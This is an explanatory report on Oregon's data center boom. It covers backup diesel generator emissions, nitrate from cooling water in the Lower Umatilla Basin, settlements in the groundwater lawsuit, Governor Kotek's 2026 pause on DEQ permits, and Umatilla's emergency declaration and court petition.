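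The board, like BLM, is part of the Interior Department and is not a regular court. The department's own judges thus found fault with a policy that the president had ordered, but their ruling was a temporary decision about which side was likely to win. The board sped up the appeals and gave BLM until September 21 to respond.

Charlestown may avoid the mistake BLM made in Nevada, because Copia applied for a data center from the start and BLM would not be converting permission for a solar plant. The ruling still makes it risky for BLM to approve Charlestown without properly studying a data center's effects there, including its noise, water use and power demand. A full study would probably delay the project more than anything Kotek did in September.

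A local government may also have little say, as Boulder City did. Townsite is about three miles outside the city, and the council voted unanimously to fight it, but the city's main recourse was to appeal after BLM had approved it.

### The state permits Charlestown would need

Copia would probably still need DEQ's permits even if BLM let it use the land. Those permits regulate exhaust and wastewater, which don't depend on who owns the site. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) noted that DEQ handles permits under both federal and state pollution law. No data center has yet tested this on federal public land in Oregon.

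Copia would need an air permit if it installed large diesel generators. The project's full name is the Charlestown Data Center and Battery Energy Storage System, so Copia may intend to use batteries for some or all of its backup power. Because batteries eventually run down, Copia might also install diesel generators if the data center must keep running through a long blackout.

Copia has also proposed a 237-megawatt battery site on 40 acres near Irrigon. Peterson, the Morrow County commissioner, hopes it will help data centers depend less on diesel. County records do not establish a connection between the site and Charlestown, according to OPB's *Company known for building data centers eyes battery farm site* (2026). In December 2024, seven months before Trump's order, a Copia subsidiary asked Morrow County for a first meeting about the batteries, so the idea probably did not begin as part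 of the federal project. The company filed its formal application in late September 2026, and the county was still reviewing it in November.

Whether Charlestown would need a water permit depends on how Copia cools the servers and where the used water goes. Kucinski (2026), a DEQ water quality official, told the Advisory Committee in March that DEQ has one kind of permit for wastewater applied to land and another for discharges into rivers and other surface water. A campus that recirculated all its water, or sent it to someone else's treatment system, might need neither. Copia's draft plan may include these details, but the company declined to discuss the project, and BLM releases the plan only in response to a federal records request.

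## Generator exhaust and wastewater in the Lower Umatilla Basin

The DEQ permits that Kotek paused in October cover exhaust from data centers' backup generators and wastewater from their cooling systems. In the Lower Umatilla Basin, the exhaust would be most dangerous in a widespread blackout, which Amazon considers very unlikely. Nitrate, mostly from farms and food processors, has contaminated wells in the basin for decades, and people disagree about how much Amazon's data centers add to the contamination.

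### Why data centers keep diesel generators

When a large data center loses power, its batteries take over for about ten minutes. The operator then starts dozens or hundreds of diesel generators, each about the size of a train car. An OPB investigation, *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026), found that the generators at Amazon's 14 data centers in the basin could supply about 3,700 megawatts. OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, has 18 megawatts of generator capacity.

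Diesel generators are reliable and relatively cheap to buy, although Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* notes that fuel and maintenance make them more expensive than batteries in the long run. Oregon's data centers had permits for 135 megawatts of backup generation in 2012. By July 2026, according to Loyd, they had 6,328 megawatts from 2,482 large generators, or about 2.5 megawatts each.

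### What an air permit limits

Diesel exhaust contains soot, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and other pollutants. A DEQ permit sets a yearly limit in tons for the whole site and an emission standard for each generator. It also restricts operating hours, fuel use or both.

A data center may run its generators for no more than 100 hours a year outside emergencies, and most permits allow less. Loyd says operators typically test each generator for 30 minutes every two weeks, or 13 hours a year, and do an annual test under load. Amazon says its generators run about 12 hours a year. DEQ is not very worried about pollution from this routine use.

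Most Oregon permits don't let data centers run generators to relieve a strained power grid, though some states allow it. The federal government can override such limits. During winter storms in 2026, the Energy Department let data centers in 14 other states and the District of Columbia run on backup power regardless of environmental restrictions.

Oregon's limits are much weaker in a blackout. DEQ does not regulate emergency generator use at sites of this class, although a data center must keep its total annual emissions, including those from emergencies, under 100 tons, above which stricter federal permit rules apply. DEQ also limits each campus to around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year. Ali Mirzakhalili, the agency's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that Amazon would probably exceed the fuel limit in a long blackout and that "we're not going to stop that."

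### OPB's blackout estimate

The permits do not state how much a data center, or several neighboring ones together, could pollute during an outage. OPB tried to estimate this for a blackout affecting all 14 Amazon sites, which lie within 30 miles of one another. *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) explains the method.

Ehrlich used the DEQ permits to build a database of every generator at the 14 sites and its power capacity. Ehrlich left out the Tier 4 generators at four of the sites, which have modern pollution controls and emit much less. The rest are Tier 2, an older and dirtier standard. Uptime Institute, a consulting firm for data center operators, and the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns for cleaner data centers, then used the data to work out a range of scenarios. They considered how much power the data centers actually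 need, how many generators would have to run and the load on each.

Ehrlich averaged their projections and published the low end, about nine tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks emit at 25 to 50 miles per hour, or about twice the emissions of all the vehicles on Oregon's roads. These comparisons apply only to nitrogen oxides, although OPB's main story applied them to pollution in general.

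Federal rules allow large Tier 2 engines to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating about 1,300 megawatts would emit nine tons an hour. That is roughly a third of the power the generators could supply, so the estimate does not assume that they would all run at full power. Columbia Riverkeeper put the capacity of the data centers operating in Morrow and Umatilla counties at about 1,770 megawatts, which makes the estimate reasonable and perhaps a little low.

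Amazon saw the calculations at several stages. It said its own numbers were much lower than those in an early version but did not explain why, and Ehrlich later found an error in that version independently. Amazon did not dispute the math in the final version but objected to the scenario, which required the whole territory of Umatilla Electric Cooperative to lose power at once. The company said this had never happened in the utility's 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power to the entire territory of a neighboring cooperative for about an hour.

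OPB could not make the same estimate for Google's data centers in The Dalles because DEQ had agreed to Google's request to treat its list of generators as a trade secret.

### One campus as an example

OPB published only totals for the 14 sites, so the figures for an average campus are those totals divided by 14. The fuel calculation below assumes that the campus uses 100 megawatts and that its generators burn about 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, which is typical for large generators.

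| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generator capacity | 3,700 MW ÷ 14 | 264 MW |
| Nitrogen oxides in a blackout | 9 tons ÷ 14 | 0.64 tons an hour |
| Nitrogen oxides from 12 hours of routine running, at the same rate | 12 × 0.64 | about 8 tons a year |
| Blackout needed to reach 100 tons for the year | (100 − 8) ÷ 0.64 | about 144 hours, or six days |
| Blackout needed to use 700,000 gallons | 700,000 ÷ (100 × 70) | 100 hours, or about four days |

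An average campus would therefore reach its yearly limits only after several days without grid power. A blackout of a few hours wouldn't put it over either limit, but could still expose people nearby to a lot of exhaust.

### What DEQ has not modeled

How bad the air would be in Boardman or Umatilla depends on wind, terrain, the height of the exhaust pipes and the distance to the nearest homes, none of which is reflected in a figure in tons per hour. Fine soot from diesel can enter the bloodstream and raise the risk of heart attacks and lung disease, and Ehrlich reported that severe effects can occur within a day of exposure. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies particulate matter and diesel exhaust as carcinogens. It does not classify nitrogen oxides as carcinogens, although Ehrlich's article stated that the organization does.

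DEQ has not modeled a blackout that affects many data centers at once. Since 2021 it has required new facilities to show that they will meet air quality standards, but it reviews their normal operation, one permit at a time. Mirzakhalili expected the combined effect of many generators to be "incredibly high". Washington State's regulators track and model diesel pollution in areas with many data centers.

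DEQ had not studied the worst case, and policymakers had not asked it for such a model. The Advisory Committee put air quality on its agenda in July, after OPB contacted the governor's office for its story. Mark Morgan, Hermiston's assistant city manager, said that local officials weren't air quality experts and relied on the state to keep the air safe.

Pollution controls could cut the generators' emissions by about 90 percent. Neither federal nor Oregon rules require them on emergency generators, because the generators run so rarely. In 2025 DEQ began offering faster permits to data centers that install a full set of controls, but by late July 2026 it had not issued any of these permits.

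A generator with pollution controls can cost more than $1 million, almost twice as much as a standard one. Amazon has roughly 1,450 generators in the basin, assuming they match the state's average size, so replacing them all might cost about $1.5 billion. The company made $78 billion in profit in 2025. Amazon told OPB that its new data centers would have only generators with controls, but did not say whether it would replace the old ones. If it keeps that promise, the permit pause will delay Amazon's cleaner generators without removing the dirtier ones it already has.

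The city of Umatilla is trying to reduce the need for diesel. Its manager, David Stockdale, is helping to plan a large battery site that could power data centers in a blackout, but he said slow negotiations with state land use regulators had stalled the project.

### How much water cooling uses

According to *AWS Water Use in Oregon* (Schilz 2026), Amazon's presentation to the Advisory Committee, the company's Oregon data centers cool their servers with outside air for 93 percent of the year. On the hottest days they also evaporate water, which reduces their peak power use by 25 to 35 percent.

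The company used 284 million gallons in Oregon in 2024. Most came from three local systems:

| Supplier | Amazon's use (million gallons) | Share of the supplier's water |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Morrow | 136 | 4% |
| City of Umatilla | 59 | 11% |
| Hermiston and its regional water system | 48 | 3% |

In 2025 Amazon withdrew about 242 million gallons, according to Amazon's *AWS Fact Sheet Oregon*.

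Columbia Riverkeeper wrote that a 100-megawatt data center consumes 100 million gallons of water a year. Amazon told the Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee that a campus of that size uses about nine million, according to the committee's *Data Centers and Water Issues* (2026). Columbia Riverkeeper's number is close to the North American industry average that Schilz cited, 0.54 liters per kilowatt-hour, which works out to about 125 million gallons. Amazon's number appears to be for its latest design. The best of these figures for existing buildings is Amazon's actual 2024 average in Oregon, 0.16 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 37 million gallons a year for 100 megawatts of constant use.

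According to Schilz's slides, a single Amazon campus uses a quarter as much water as one irrigated crop circle. The committee's summary gives the impression that this figure covers all of Amazon's Oregon data centers together. By the same measure, their total for 2024 was about three crop circles' worth, which is still very little in a region covered with them.

### Why nitrate becomes more concentrated

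When water evaporates in a cooling system, whatever was dissolved in it stays behind, including nitrate. The concentration rises as the system recirculates the remaining water, until the operator has to drain some and add fresh water. Operators also add chemicals to prevent scale, corrosion and microbial growth.

In the radio interview transcribed in Hernandez's article, Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action cited PDX90, an Amazon data center in the middle of Boardman. In July 2025, the city water going in contained 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter, well under the federal drinking water limit of 10. A month later, the water coming out contained five times as much, or about 21 milligrams per liter. Lay cautioned that the two samples might not have come from the same water.

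If it was similar water, about four-fifths of it had evaporated. A thousand gallons went in, 200 came out, and the 200 held all the nitrate that had been in the thousand. Cooper (2025), in *How Oregon's Data Center Boom is Supercharging a Water Crisis*, a *Rolling Stone* investigation, reported a similar change at data centers that the Port of Morrow supplied: up to 13 parts per million going in and averages as high as 56 coming out. (A part per million is the same as a milligram per liter here.)

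Amazon replied to Cooper that it does not add nitrate to its water. This fits Lay's account, because a data center can raise the concentration of nitrate in the water it discharges without adding any.

### Where the wastewater goes

Data centers in Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla connect to city sewers on terms the cities set. Other data centers send their wastewater to the Port of Morrow, which mixes it with waste from farms and food plants, stores it in lagoons and pumps it onto fields. Near Umatilla, Amazon and local governments built pipelines that carry spent cooling water to irrigation canals. Amazon reports in *Oregon community and AWS work together to benefit local agriculture* that 96 percent of the spent cooling water is reused this way. Hermiston is working with DEQ on a similar plan.

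A data center that discharges water itself needs a permit from DEQ. *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026) lists four kinds of permit. A general permit has standard terms for many similar sites, while DEQ writes an individual permit for one site.

| Destination | General permit | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Up to 25,000 gallons a day | More than 25,000 |
| River or other surface water | Up to 500,000 gallons a day | More than 500,000 |

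Amazon says a full campus of its latest design uses about 22 million gallons of water a year, almost all of it from June to August, or roughly 240,000 gallons a day in summer. If four-fifths of that evaporated, the campus would discharge about 48,000 gallons a day. Discharging that much to land would require an individual permit, but discharging it to a river would not.

When the wastewater goes to a city or the port, DEQ mainly regulates that public body, not the data center. Kucinski told the Advisory Committee that some companies were reluctant to disclose their source water, additives and recirculation rates, and that the missing details delayed permits. He also said he knew of no universal requirement for data centers to test the water they discharge.

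### Nitrate in the basin's wells

DEQ has sampled the basin's groundwater since 1991. The average nitrate level across a group of wells rose from 9.2 parts per million in 1992 to 15.3 in 2015, according to Cooper. The article gives the increase as 46 percent, but it is 66 percent. The average was already close to the federal limit in 1992, almost two decades before Amazon opened its first data center in the basin in 2011.

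In June 2022 Jim Doherty, then a Morrow County commissioner, had tap water from six homes tested, and all six exceeded the limit. He then tested 70 more wells, and 68 exceeded it, with an average almost four times the limit. The county declared an emergency and began delivering water. Many of the people affected live in mobile homes with private wells, while newer developments in Boardman get city water from deeper in the aquifer.

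Too much nitrate can cause serious illness in newborns, and researchers have linked it to some cancers. The evidence that it has made people ill in Morrow County is much weaker. Doherty and a county health official asked about medical problems as they collected samples, and Doherty said they heard of at least 25 miscarriages in the first 30 homes. This was an informal survey with no comparison group, so it can't show that nitrate caused the miscarriages. When a speaker's slides for the Advisory Committee included a claim that people had died from nitrate contamination, a committee member pointed out that the Oregon Health Authority had not identified nitrate as the direct cause of those deaths.

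### How much of the nitrate is Amazon's

Former DEQ staff who spoke to Cooper blamed the port's practice of spreading wastewater on sandy soil, which holds little nitrogen. Greg Pettit, who worked at the agency for 38 years, said that the more water the port applies, the faster nitrogen moves down to the aquifer. Cooper argued that Amazon "supercharged" the process by adding to the port's wastewater. Columbia Riverkeeper repeats this claim but links to Cooper's article, so its statement is not separate evidence.

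Amazon's water figures suggest that "supercharged" is too strong. Evaporation concentrates a data center's wastewater but also reduces its volume. If four-fifths of the 136 million gallons from the port evaporated, about 27 million were left to dispose of, less than 1 percent of the water the port supplies in a year.

The amount of nitrogen also looks small. The 136 million gallons would contain about 15,000 pounds at 13 parts per million, the highest level Cooper reported in the incoming water. Potato growers in the region commonly apply 300 pounds or more per acre, so a single 125-acre field could receive more than twice that much. The port had also pumped much of this nitrogen out of the ground. Still, the calculation relies on Amazon's own data for one year, and even a small addition is unwelcome in an aquifer that already exceeds the limit.

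Amazon told Cooper that its water volumes were too small to have "any meaningful impact on water quality", and blamed fertilizer, manure, septic systems and food processing. Lamb Weston, which makes french fries, said DEQ had confirmed that spreading food processing water accounted for "only a very small percent" of the nitrate. Neither company gave Cooper a figure for its own share.

The former DEQ official who oversaw the port's permit was especially critical of winter spraying, when no crops are growing to absorb the nitrogen. Amazon's data centers use nearly all their water in summer, although the port can store wastewater for later. The port said in October 2025 that it would end winter spraying, and its director said it had worked with DEQ on the ban.

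### The lawsuit and the settlements

Residents are trying to make the polluters pay through a federal class action under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which regulates waste disposal. In June 2026, a judge allowed the case to proceed toward trial, as OPB reported in *Federal judge clears path for Eastern Oregon nitrate pollution lawsuit* (2026).

In March, Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle claims of nitrate pollution (OPB, *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution*, 2026). It denies the allegations, and the court has not ruled on whether its data centers polluted the groundwater. The settlement has only preliminary approval, and a hearing is set for January 12, 2027 (McNamara, *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon*, 2026). The money would extend public water lines, improve treatment and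 help some households drill down to cleaner water in the basalt.

Two other defendants have also settled: Madison Ranches, a large farm, will pay $6.2 million, according to OPB's *Oregon farm to pay $6.2 million in settlement over Lower Umatilla Basin* (2026), and Lamb Weston will pay $25 million, according to OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026). Amazon's $20.5 million is about 40 percent of the $51.7 million total, but this doesn't show that Amazon caused 40 percent of the pollution, because a wealthy company may pay to avoid a trial. The residents' lawyers did not include Amazon among "the main polluters" in Hagens Berman's *$20.5M Settlement Reached with Amazon Data Services Inc*, but they were listing the defendants they still intended to pursue, so the omission is weak evidence in Amazon's favor.

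The companies also blame one another. Before it settled, Lamb Weston asked the court to add two other food processors, J.R. Simplot and Shearer's Foods, to the lawsuit (Figueroa, 2026, *Eastern Oregon food processor points fingers in nitrate pollution lawsuit*). The port, Threemile Canyon Farms, Portland General Electric and Columbia River Processing have not settled, and the trial is due in 2027.

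Amazon points to the $400 million it says it is spending on water projects in Eastern Oregon, and says it replenishes nearly four times the water its data centers there use (Amazon, 2026). In March, about $140 million of that money had been committed but not spent. Replenishment adds water but doesn't necessarily remove nitrate. The treatment plants that Amazon is funding for Umatilla and the port could do more to reduce the nitrate in its own wastewater. They will replace well water with water from the Columbia River, and if the river water contains less nitrate, the cooling systems will have less to concentrate. Schilz expected the port's new supply in April 2027.

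## The pause on air and water permits

On October 9, 2026, Kotek told DEQ Director Leah Feldon to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 1, 2027. Companies can't build most large data centers without these permits, so the order came close to the statewide moratorium that Kotek had said only the Legislature could enact.

Kotek sent DEQ a letter telling it to stop issuing data center permits. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported that she was replying to an update, dated October 6, on the agency's air permitting process. DEQ had been trying to speed that process up. In November 2025, less than a year before the letter, Oregon DEQ (2025) gave a House committee a list of improvements that included new permit teams, 10-year terms for some permits that used to last five, and a standard template for data center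 permits.

Kotek's stated reasons for the pause were about timing and applied whether or not a particular project would break pollution rules. She said she wanted to "evaluate and digest recommendations" from the Advisory Committee and leave room for changes to law or regulation during the 2027 legislative session. In mid-September the committee had published 20 pages of preliminary findings and questions, not the analysis of costs and benefits that Kotek had originally requested, and it was still taking public comments when she wrote to Feldon. Her office later added that Oregonians expected "thoughtful, responsible decisions" about data centers.

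### The permits covered

Kotek's order covers two types of air permit and two types of water permit, according to *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026).

| Permit | What it allows | Which data centers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Air Contaminant Discharge Permit | Building and running a smaller source of air pollution | Most large ones, for their generators |
| Title V permit | Running a major source of air pollution | None in Oregon so far |
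| National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System permit | Discharging wastewater to a river or other surface water | Those that discharge there directly |
| Water Pollution Control Facility permit | Discharging wastewater to land | Those that dispose of it there themselves |

The order lists the Title V permit even though, as Loyd told the Advisory Committee in July, no Oregon data center counts as a major source. The data centers all accept yearly limits that keep them out of that category. Without Title V in the order, a company might have tried to avoid the pause by applying for the stricter permit.

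Expansions matter because data center campuses grow in stages. A company that adds a building usually adds generators, and DEQ has to approve those too. A company that wanted to generate its own power would probably also need DEQ's approval. In an emissions assessment for a site called PDX109, Amazon Data Services, an Amazon subsidiary, estimated the air pollution from a set of fuel cells and mapped a proposed natural gas pipeline.

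New York had paused environmental permits for data centers in July through a formal executive order. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the order applies only to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It lasts until a state agency finishes an environmental study. Reports of Kotek's order mention no minimum size, and her pause ends on a fixed date, whether or not a study of the industry is finished.

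### Wastewater permits for cities and counties

In six cities that Kucinski listed, including Portland, Hillsboro and The Dalles, data centers send wastewater to the city sewer and so usually don't need their own water permits. Kotek therefore told DEQ to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, as well as applications for data centers' own water permits. Otherwise, a company could have connected to a sewer, and the city could have asked DEQ for permission to handle the extra wastewater. A city can still accept a new data center's wastewater if its existing permit leaves enough room, but the data center would need an air permit.

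It is fairly easy to tell when a city is modifying a permit for a data center. It is harder to tell whether a renewal is for one, because cities have to renew their permits periodically anyway, and in a place like Umatilla the same application may cover both existing and future data centers. A city that applies on time can normally keep operating under its old permit while it waits, so a delayed renewal wouldn't shut down the city's sewers, but it could prevent the city from accepting more wastewater, including from other industries.

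It is unclear whether DEQ can still change the permit of the Port of Morrow, which takes wastewater from several of Amazon's data centers. The port is neither a city nor a county, and OPB's description of the order does not mention ports. The order might also delay projects that would reduce pollution or save water. Hermiston has been working with DEQ on a plan to send used cooling water to irrigation canals. If the plan requires a modified wastewater permit, the city may have to wait until July.

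### Why the order applies to private land

In September, Kotek used the state's power over its own land, but in October she used its power to regulate pollution, which covers generators and wastewater anywhere in Oregon.

The air permit is more important than the water permit because nearly every large data center needs one for its diesel generators, while a data center may not need a water permit. The permit for a smaller source of air pollution covers both construction and operation, so a company can't put up the buildings during the pause and get permission for the generators afterward.

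Morrow County can still rezone farmland, approve site plans and negotiate tax deals, but that is no longer enough to get a large data center built.

The October order could also hold up a known project, because Amazon had an application under review at DEQ when Kotek wrote her letter. The September pause had not held up any known project. By October, Kotek's office had told the Oregon Capital Chronicle that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to the Chronicle's story in The Corvallis Advocate.

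### What the order leaves alone

Data centers that already have their permits can keep running, and their generators can emit as much as before. Companies can also finish buildings for which DEQ has already issued permits. Cleanview listed 12 data centers under construction in Oregon in 2026, and most of the large ones presumably had air permits before work began. A data center that still needed a water permit could end up with a finished building and no approved way to dispose of its wastewater.

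Small data centers may also be able to go ahead. A telecommunications company's equipment room, for example, may have too little backup generation to need an air permit and is unlikely to discharge cooling water. Kotek's office accurately described the order as a pause on "certain air and water permits", but those are the permits that matter for a company like Amazon.

### How DEQ carries it out

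DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB in November that agency staff continue to draft data center permits but stop work on each one when it reaches the public comment stage.

This makes the delay much shorter for some companies than for others. If a draft was ready for public comment on the day of Kotek's letter, the company must wait almost nine months before DEQ resumes work on it. If staff finish the draft in May 2027, the company loses about two months. A company whose draft would not have been ready before July loses no time unless the pause continues. By July, DEQ could have a backlog of completed drafts, and it might issue several permits fairly soon afterward if the Legislature has not changed the rules.

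Sparrow's explanation does not make clear whether DEQ will publish a finished draft and collect comments on it before stopping. Publishing it would be better for residents who want to know what a company is planning, because they could spend the pause studying the proposed limits on generators and fuel. Otherwise, they might not see those limits until the summer of 2027.

In October, Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action said he expected data center development to pause until the Legislature could act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be." Construction of new projects does seem to be on hold, but paperwork for them continues.

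### The Boardman application and others

News reports have identified only one affected application, which is for an air permit for Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman. Public comment on the permit opened in early September, so it had already reached the point at which staff now stop work. DEQ is almost certainly holding it, although Sparrow did not name it.

Oregon Rural Action said residents had sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing on the permit, and 700 people had signed a petition for one. The group said Feldon had the final say on approval. DEQ could use the pause to hold the hearing, but if staff followed Sparrow's description strictly, the hearing would have to wait too.

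The best candidate for the project behind this application is PDX 154, a campus just east of Boardman's airport. *Amazon plans another data center southwest of Tri-Cities* (Beaver, 2026) reported that Morrow County's planning commission approved it on March 31. It would have four buildings totaling 816,000 square feet, one of which may be the 75-megawatt building that Cleanview lists at the airport. An air permit would be a natural next step after the county's approval. PDX 154 may also need a water permit, because Amazon plans two wastewater evaporation ponds there, each covering two acres. This doesn't prove that DEQ was reviewing PDX 154, and the project could instead be Amazon's much larger Exascale site.

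Several other projects could be affected, now or later:

| Project | Where it stood | Likely effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Boardman air permit | Public comment opened in early September | Held |
| Amazon's PDX 154 | County approved it in March | Held, if this is the project above; otherwise no air permit before July |
| Amazon's Exascale site | County rezoned it in 2025 | No air permit before July |
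| Rowan's Percheron | County rezoned it in 2023 | No air permit before July, unless it already has one |
| City of Umatilla's industrial wastewater permit | DEQ planned to issue it in 2026 | Held, if the city needs it for new data centers |

The last row comes from a permit schedule published by Oregon DEQ. The schedule also lists 2026 permit dates for sewage treatment plants in Pendleton, Heppner and Arlington. Kotek's order shouldn't affect the Pendleton and Heppner permits unless the cities want them for data centers. The effect on Arlington's permit is less certain because Amazon owns land there.

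Judging by DEQ's past permits, the pause could hold up about 520 megawatts of backup generators at data centers between October 9 and July 1. That is roughly 200 generators, or enough for two of Amazon's average campuses in the basin. The estimate assumes that DEQ would have kept permitting about 714 megawatts a year, its average from 2022 to 2025, when the permitted total grew from 3,740 to 5,881 megawatts by Loyd's figures. The true number could be quite different, since a single very large campus might account for all of it. Cleanview's list of 34 planned data centers is a poor guide to the number of applications at DEQ, because some of those companies may not have applied yet and one application can cover several buildings.

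### How the order became public

Kotek did not announce the permit pause, although she had announced the one in September. Oregon Rural Action obtained her letter and circulated it by email on October 13, four days after she sent it. The governor's office then gave OPB the letter and Feldon's update.

That evening Kotek had her final debate with Christine Drazan, her Republican opponent. The Capital Chronicle reported that the governor had spent the preceding days publicizing other matters, including an executive order on health care costs, and had for more than two months declined its requests to discuss data centers.

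It is not clear why Kotek kept quiet about the order. She was probably not trying to hide it from voters, since most likely voters favored a temporary ban. She may have regarded the letter as an ordinary instruction to an agency, or wanted to tell DEQ before the public. Companies and local governments instead learned of a major change in state policy from an advocacy group that had campaigned for it.

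### Amazon's objections

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said that Kotek had issued the directive "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with the workers, businesses and local governments it would affect. The complaint is fair, since Kotek's remarks at the September rally had given the company little reason to expect a permit freeze a month later.

Kellogg also said that the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment. The statement named no projects and gave no exact figures. The ECOnorthwest study provides some numbers for comparison:

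| | Jobs in Oregon |
|---|---|
| Construction of data centers, direct | 3,900 |
| Operation of existing data centers, direct | 2,630 |
| Operation, including suppliers and workers' spending | 10,400 |

The estimates for existing data centers can help test Amazon's claims, although, as McNamara pointed out, they do not measure how many jobs the pause puts at risk. By the study's figures, the average facility in Eastern Oregon directly employs about 32 people. PDX 154's four buildings are close to the average size, so together they would employ around 125 people. Amazon would need at least two such campuses to reach "hundreds" of permanent jobs, or only one if it counted contractors.

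The investment claim is easier to believe. At the price per square foot Rowan expected for Percheron, PDX 154 alone would cost around $2 billion, and Exascale would presumably cost much more.

The figure of "thousands of construction jobs" is plausible only if Amazon was about to start several large projects or if the pause lasts long enough to interrupt work. Crews on projects that already have permits can keep working for now. The Advisory Committee's preliminary report noted that campuses expand over many years and so provide continuing construction work. A gap in new permits could therefore leave crews without work once the current buildings are finished.

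"Eliminate" is too strong for a delay of less than nine months, unless Amazon cancels its projects or builds them elsewhere. Beaver reported in April that Amazon was working to buy 500 acres from the Port of Walla Walla, in neighboring Washington, for a $5 billion data center project. Amazon made that plan months before Kotek's order, so it is not evidence that the pause drove investment out of Oregon. But it makes the threat of moving more credible, especially if companies come to expect Kotek to extend the pause.

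### Why supporters want a law

Lay welcomed the pause but said it was not enough. "We need new laws to protect all of Oregon from these massive corporations," he told OPB. He wanted the Legislature to address data centers' water and electricity use and the non-disclosure agreements that keep residents from learning about the facilities.

A permit pause can do little about those problems. DEQ's air permits limit exhaust but not electricity use, and its water permits cover what a data center discharges but not how much water it takes in. The agency has no authority over whether a city council signs a non-disclosure agreement. Even on air pollution, a pause only delays new generators, while a law could require pollution controls on existing ones.

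The pause is also much shorter than the three-year moratorium that Oregon Rural Action wants, and easier to undo. Kotek created it with a letter, and she or a later governor could end it with another. If the Legislature passes nothing and Kotek does not extend the pause, DEQ can resume issuing permits on July 1 under the same rules as before.

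## Umatilla's emergency declaration and court petition

On October 20, 2026, eleven days after Kotek told DEQ to stop issuing data center permits, the Umatilla City Council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss". Three weeks later, the city and Umatilla County asked a circuit court to make DEQ resume processing the permits. They have a serious legal argument, but their loss estimates are hard to check, partly because both governments have signed secrecy agreements with Amazon.

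### What the declaration does

Oregon law lets a city council or county board declare a local emergency. Deschutes County's *A Resolution Declaring a Countywide State of Emergency* (2026), for example, declared one in response to a drought. The state defines an emergency to include a human-made event that threatens widespread financial loss, and the Umatilla council's wording closely follows that definition.

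An emergency declaration can help a local government spend money quickly and ask for outside help. When Umatilla County's commissioners declared an emergency over five wildfires in July, they could seek more state and federal aid, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Umatilla County issues an emergency fire declaration* (2026). A declaration is of little use against a state policy like the pause, because the governor who ordered the pause also decides on state emergency aid, and the declaration doesn't bind DEQ.

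The emergency declaration's purpose was mainly political. OPB reported that councilors hoped it would help them persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other towns with data centers, or take legal action. City Manager David Stockdale wrote to the council that Umatilla shouldn't have to "wait until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost, or essential services are compromised".

Kotek had herself declared an emergency in January 2025 because of a risk of "economic shutdown" in Morrow and Umatilla counties, according to *Governor Kotek Declares State of Emergency Due to Risk of Economic Shutdown*, from the Oregon Governor's Office. Her declaration made an exception to the Port of Morrow's DEQ permit so that the port could spread wastewater on certain low-risk fields if necessary. A governor's emergency declaration can therefore change how DEQ's limits apply, but a city's cannot.

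### The money at risk

The city and county have named four kinds of loss:

| What they say is at risk | Amount | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments to the city | $2.5 million a year | Data center companies |
| Water infrastructure | About $12 million, once | Developers |
| Tax relief for homeowners on a police station bond | No total given | Developers, in part |
| Additional private investment in the city and county | More than $1.2 billion | Private investors |

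The first three figures come from the city's statements in October and the last from the November petition. They can't be added together. Most of the $1.2 billion would presumably go into buildings and equipment, and local governments would receive only a small part of it, through taxes and fees set by their agreements with the companies.

The $2.5 million is significant for a town of Umatilla's size, at about $340 a year for each of the 7,363 people counted there in the 2020 census, some of whom were inmates of a state prison. But the city expected this money from new development and was not yet receiving it. Megaw (2026), in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*, pointed out that the declaration did not mean Umatilla faced an immediate budget shortfall. Stockdale also ruled out bankruptcy, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Oregon city declares state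 of emergency over data center ban*.

If the payments started about nine months late, the length of the pause, the city would lose roughly $1.8 million. The city warned that the effects could last two years or longer, which would raise the loss to at least $5 million. The delay could plausibly outlast the pause, because DEQ may have a backlog in July and companies may have to reschedule construction. The loss would become permanent only if a company gave up on its project.

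Umatilla has four data center projects in progress. Megaw reported that one is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is about halfway, and two are still under contract. Because DEQ stops work only at the public comment stage, the pause is most likely to delay the project furthest along, and the two still under contract may lose little time if it ends on schedule.

The $12 million for water infrastructure is harder to judge. If the improvements would mostly serve new data centers, the city would need fewer of them without those projects, but if they would also replace old pipes or supply new homes, residents would lose improvements they need anyway.

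The tax relief for homeowners is small. Before a November 2025 vote on a bond for a new police station, City of Umatilla (2025) estimated the tax at $0.27 per $1,000 of assessed property value, or $54 a year for a home assessed at $200,000. The owner of that home would lose at most that much for each year without the relief. However, the bonds can run for 20 years, so the amount would add up if the new developments never came.

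The city also warned of delayed revenue for the county and the local school, fire and hospital districts, but the figures reported in October did not include separate totals for them.

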